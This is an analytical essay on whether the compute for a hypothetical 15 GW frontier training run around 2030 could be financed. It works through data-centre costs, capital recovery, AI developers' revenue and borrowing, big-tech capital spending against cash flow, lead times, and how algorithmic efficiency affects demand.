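Prices and waiting lists help show whether supply or demand is the limit at a given time. In 2026 high-bandwidth memory was scarce and GPU rental prices were rising, so supply was the limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. But this evidence is about 2026, and the example run depends on orders that developers would place in 2027 and 2028.

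### What the example run would cost

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. The gigawatt is IT power. The example run's 15 GW of facility power corresponds to 12.8 GW of IT power, so its data centres would cost

12.8 × $38 billion = $486 billion

Multiplying by 15 instead would give $570 billion, which counts the cooling twice.

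This calculation assumes that a gigawatt will cost the same in 2029 as in 2026, although its chips will provide more computing power. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs draws about 132 kW, so 1 GW of IT power runs about 545,000 GPUs, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, at roughly $27,500 per H100-equivalent. The example run's 36 million H100-equivalents would cost $13,500 each, about half as much. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, the price will halve in a little under three years, by early 2029. The assumption is therefore reasonable, but a developer that bought most of its chips before then would pay more.

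Other estimates per gigawatt range from about $30 billion to $50 billion. The podcast's article projects that $2 trillion will buy about 66 GW in 2030, which would put the cost of the example run at $390 billion. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the run would cost $640 billion.

For comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. The example run's sites would cost about four-fifths of that $600 billion.

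The data centres would still be useful after the run, so only part of their cost belongs to it. To spread the price over an asset's life, Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor, which gives the equal yearly payment that repays the price with interest:

yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the life in years. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, equivalent to about 9% interest over five and a half years, and 0.13 for buildings. With running costs included, the total comes to $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt. The example run's sites would therefore cost $109 billion a year, and 200 days of their time would cost $60 billion.

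The chips' lifespan affects the cost more than the interest rate does. If developers have to replace the chips after three years, as predicted in the podcast's article, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion per gigawatt and the run costs $91 billion. If the chips last seven years, the run costs $49 billion. Raising the interest rate by two percentage points would increase the yearly payment on the chips by only about 6%.

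### The revenue that would repay it

To recover just the $60 billion, a model would have to bring in $150 billion if its developer kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. It would have to do so in one year if a better model replaced it after that, or at $75 billion a year if it sold for two years.

Developers are unlikely to use their whole fleet for one training run, so they have to be able to afford a larger fleet than the run needs. The table assumes that a company spends half its revenue on compute and that the other half goes to staff, other costs and profit.

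| Share of the fleet used for the run | IT power of the fleet | Cost to build | Yearly cost | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8 GW | $486 billion | $109 billion | $218 billion |
| 50% | 25.6 GW | $970 billion | $218 billion | $435 billion |
| 25% | 51.2 GW | $1.95 trillion | $435 billion | $870 billion |

Limiting compute spending to half of revenue is a little stricter than current practice. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue had reached a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so compute took about 60% of it. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, when its revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year.

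Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 6.7-fold to reach the $435 billion in the middle row. Doubling every year would get it there in spring 2029, early enough for the example run, but growing 50% a year would take until spring 2031, which is too late. Reaching the $870 billion in the bottom row would take until spring 2030 even with annual doubling.

The money has to be committed before the revenue arrives. Data centres that open in mid-2030 need orders by about mid-2028, when annual doubling would have brought Anthropic's revenue to about $240 billion. Lenders and suppliers would have to believe the doubling would continue.

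### Evidence that spending will continue

Developers' spending has grown faster than the example run requires. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending doubled each year from that quarterly rate, it would reach $218 billion a year in early 2029 and $435 billion in early 2030, which are the yearly costs in the bottom two rows of the table.

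Revenue has supported this growth. You and Bye report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their combined revenue had more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic's finances also improved. In December 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before items such as depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. By the following summer, the company was pointing to its first profit.

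The growth could be temporary. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely in late 2025, much as chatbots did when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's growth then slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. They also calculate that tripling every year would bring revenue to the size of the current world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow by then unless AI transforms the economy. The example run needs much less growth than that, as two more triplings after August 2026 would bring the two companies' combined revenue to about $945 billion.

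Developers have also been able to borrow before their revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The lenders rely on Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and on Google for similar support for the data centre leases.

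Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest group of loans that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its support. The difference partly reflects the value of that support, but also the fact that the unsupported loans are repaid last. Lenders were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself, but they put seven times as much money into the loans that Broadcom backs.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute growth in the near term. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of deployments by 2028, which is more than the example run needs. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip Lease Debt in 60 Days* describes further borrowing of this kind, though its total may overlap with Epoch AI's. But $50 billion is only about a tenth of the cost of the example run's sites, and a supplier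 can guarantee only so much debt before lenders doubt the supplier.

Cloud companies were still increasing their investment too. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft had cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies' late deliveries of capacity, which suggests a shortage of supply rather than of demand.

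### Evidence that spending will slow

Those companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own operations. Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. The two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026, and *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the crossover at the end of October. The table extends both trends, setting each to 100 at the crossover.

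| Years after the crossover | Capital spending | Cash from operations | Share to raise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 123 | 28% |
| 2 | 289 | 151 | 48% |
| 3 | 491 | 186 | 62% |

Spending at the crossover would be about $840 billion a year, four times Fitzgerald's quarterly figure. If it grew 70% a year for three more years, the gap in the third year would be about $2.6 trillion, which companies would have to fill from savings, loans or new shares. Large technology companies were on course to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That implies a total of about $3.8 trillion, so the gap would equal about two-thirds of all investment-grade corporate bonds issued that year.

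Companies can stay profitable after the crossover because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, and all five were profitable in early 2026. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle crossed first and Microsoft won't cross until the third quarter of 2028. Amazon is among the most stretched. TNW (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

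Analysts expect spending growth to slow sharply. FactSet (2026) gives estimates for the five companies of more than $690 billion in 2026 and more than $900 billion in 2028, or growth of about 14% a year. If chips improved 30% a year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.5-fold a year, which is between the two slower sales projections used for the chip counts. But analysts have underestimated this spending before. TNW reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

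Epoch AI also argues that once OpenAI and Anthropic can't take a much larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth in their compute would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth.

Regulators worry about the debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank put the potential exposure of the largest cloud companies at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as existing debt. The warning means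 that a single large default could make lenders more cautious about every developer at once, though it isn't a forecast that spending will fall. The supplier guarantees that helped Anthropic borrow are an example of a connection through which stress could spread.

Share prices had already become unstable, and the Bank describes repeated swings in investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, but they don't cancel existing orders. The spending plans that Fitzgerald lists date from before the worst falls, so companies may have changed them since.

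Competition could also reduce the revenue that supports the borrowing. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones, and that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue. If many customers are satisfied with cheaper models, a developer will find it harder to earn back $60 billion spent on a single training run.

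This evidence supports continued growth through 2027 better than it supports the example run. Developers have borrowed tens of billions of dollars based on expected revenue, but they haven't yet had to borrow hundreds of billions, or to borrow after a disappointing year.

### Will longer lead times slow growth?

Growth might slow even if investors remain optimistic. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will expand in steps, because the returns on a 1000-fold expansion are too uncertain for them to pay for it all at once. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Larger steps have longer lead times (the time from planning a project to using it), so investors wait longer for the results of each step.

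| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

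Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was growing it 2.2-fold a year. That growth would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

A simple calculation reproduces the delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about five steps of 2.2-fold each. If lead times grow by one year for each tenfold increase, each step adds log₁₀(2.2), or 0.34 years, to the lead time. The five steps then take 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years longer, for a total delay of 5.1 years. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that lead times grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, which would reduce the delay to 1.7 years.

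The result also depends on the starting point. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would cost $60 billion to $70 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Starting from there, the same method gives a trillion-dollar fleet in mid-2029 without delays and around the start of 2032 with them. Half of that fleet could complete the example run.

Data centres haven't taken longer to build as they have grown. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. When Epoch made its lead-time argument, it expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but later projections put that in 2028. Chip factories may also be quicker to build than the table suggests, since TSMC expects its new fab in Tainan to start production within 20 months of the announcement.

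A more basic reason to doubt that lead times rise with total spending is that a developer can build a dozen sites at once, so a 13 GW fleet need not take longer than a 1 GW one. Anthropic's borrowing paid for five data centres with different owners. Building in parallel works until the sites need more chips, transformers or electricians than existing suppliers can provide. The Stargate site in Abilene had over 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, so at the same rate the example run's sites would need more than 60,000.

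The other premise, that investors wait for results, has more support. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says that small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one or two years later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A developer that buys too much capacity could go out of business. But investors can learn something before a project is finished. Anthropic's revenue figures change from month to month, and its TPU lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

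The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold annual rate that Epoch AI started from. The slowdown could still come later in the decade, when growth depends more on new chip factories. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its annual growth will slow from threefold to 2.5-fold.

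Epoch AI applies the argument to a developer's whole stock of compute and thinks the largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two.

### Better algorithms can raise or lower demand

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* puts this improvement at about threefold a year for the initial training of language models. At that rate, a developer in mid-2030 could use only 2e27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, to match a 5e29 FLOP run that used mid-2025 methods. If buyers wanted a fixed level of ability, developers would not need the 5e29 FLOP run in the example.

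Whether total demand rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If efficiency triples and the price of AI services falls to a third, the amount of compute bought changes by a factor of

3^(e − 1)

where e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e is 0.5, compute purchases fall by 42%. If e is 1.5, they rise by 73%. Both outcomes occur in other markets. More efficient irrigation and plumbing have often led people to use more water, while more efficient cars have mostly just reduced fuel costs.

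Epoch AI expects better algorithms to increase spending on AI compute for now. They raise the return on a large training run, because the same compute produces a better model. They also make AI cheap enough to replace other inputs, including human labour. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than 1000-fold while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that spending can rise as algorithms improve, but not that the improvements caused the rise. Spending might have risen even faster without them.

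Spending on ordinary computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000 as they became cheaper, then fell as a share of the economy because most buyers had what they needed. AI has since reversed the decline. Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. If AI can do an ever wider range of paid work, its market will take much longer to saturate than the market for personal computers did.

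MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from methods that improve efficiency more as compute increases. A developer that stops scaling up would miss part of those gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Those experiments increase demand for chips, but they use chips that could otherwise go to the final training run.

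### Serving users instead of training larger models

Total demand for compute can keep rising while the largest run stays the same size, because developers also need chips to serve their customers. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues cited an estimate that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold. Even with the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents that Epoch AI later measured, supply would fall further behind demand. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers could sell most of the capacity they now use for training.

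Anthropic earns about $1.60 in revenue for each dollar it spends on compute, including research compute. If it could sell all of the example run's $60 billion of compute at that rate, using it for training instead would mean giving up nearly $100 billion in revenue. Chips that serve customers also bring in money immediately, while a training run pays off only if the new model is much better than the one already on sale.

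Developers can't stop training altogether, since much of their recent revenue growth came from more capable models. But they can improve a model without making any single training run larger. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, consists largely of running the model. According to the podcast's article, medium-sized data centres can do this work, so chips at many sites can alternate between serving users and training.

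Yearly changes in the share of a fleet used for the largest run compound quickly. If a developer's fleet triples in computing power each year for four years from September 2026, but the share used for its largest run halves each year, the fleet becomes 81 times as powerful while the largest run grows only fivefold. If the first of these runs is GPT-6 Astra's, estimated at 9.4e26 FLOP, the largest run of September 2030 would use about 4.8e27 FLOP, or 1% of the example run.
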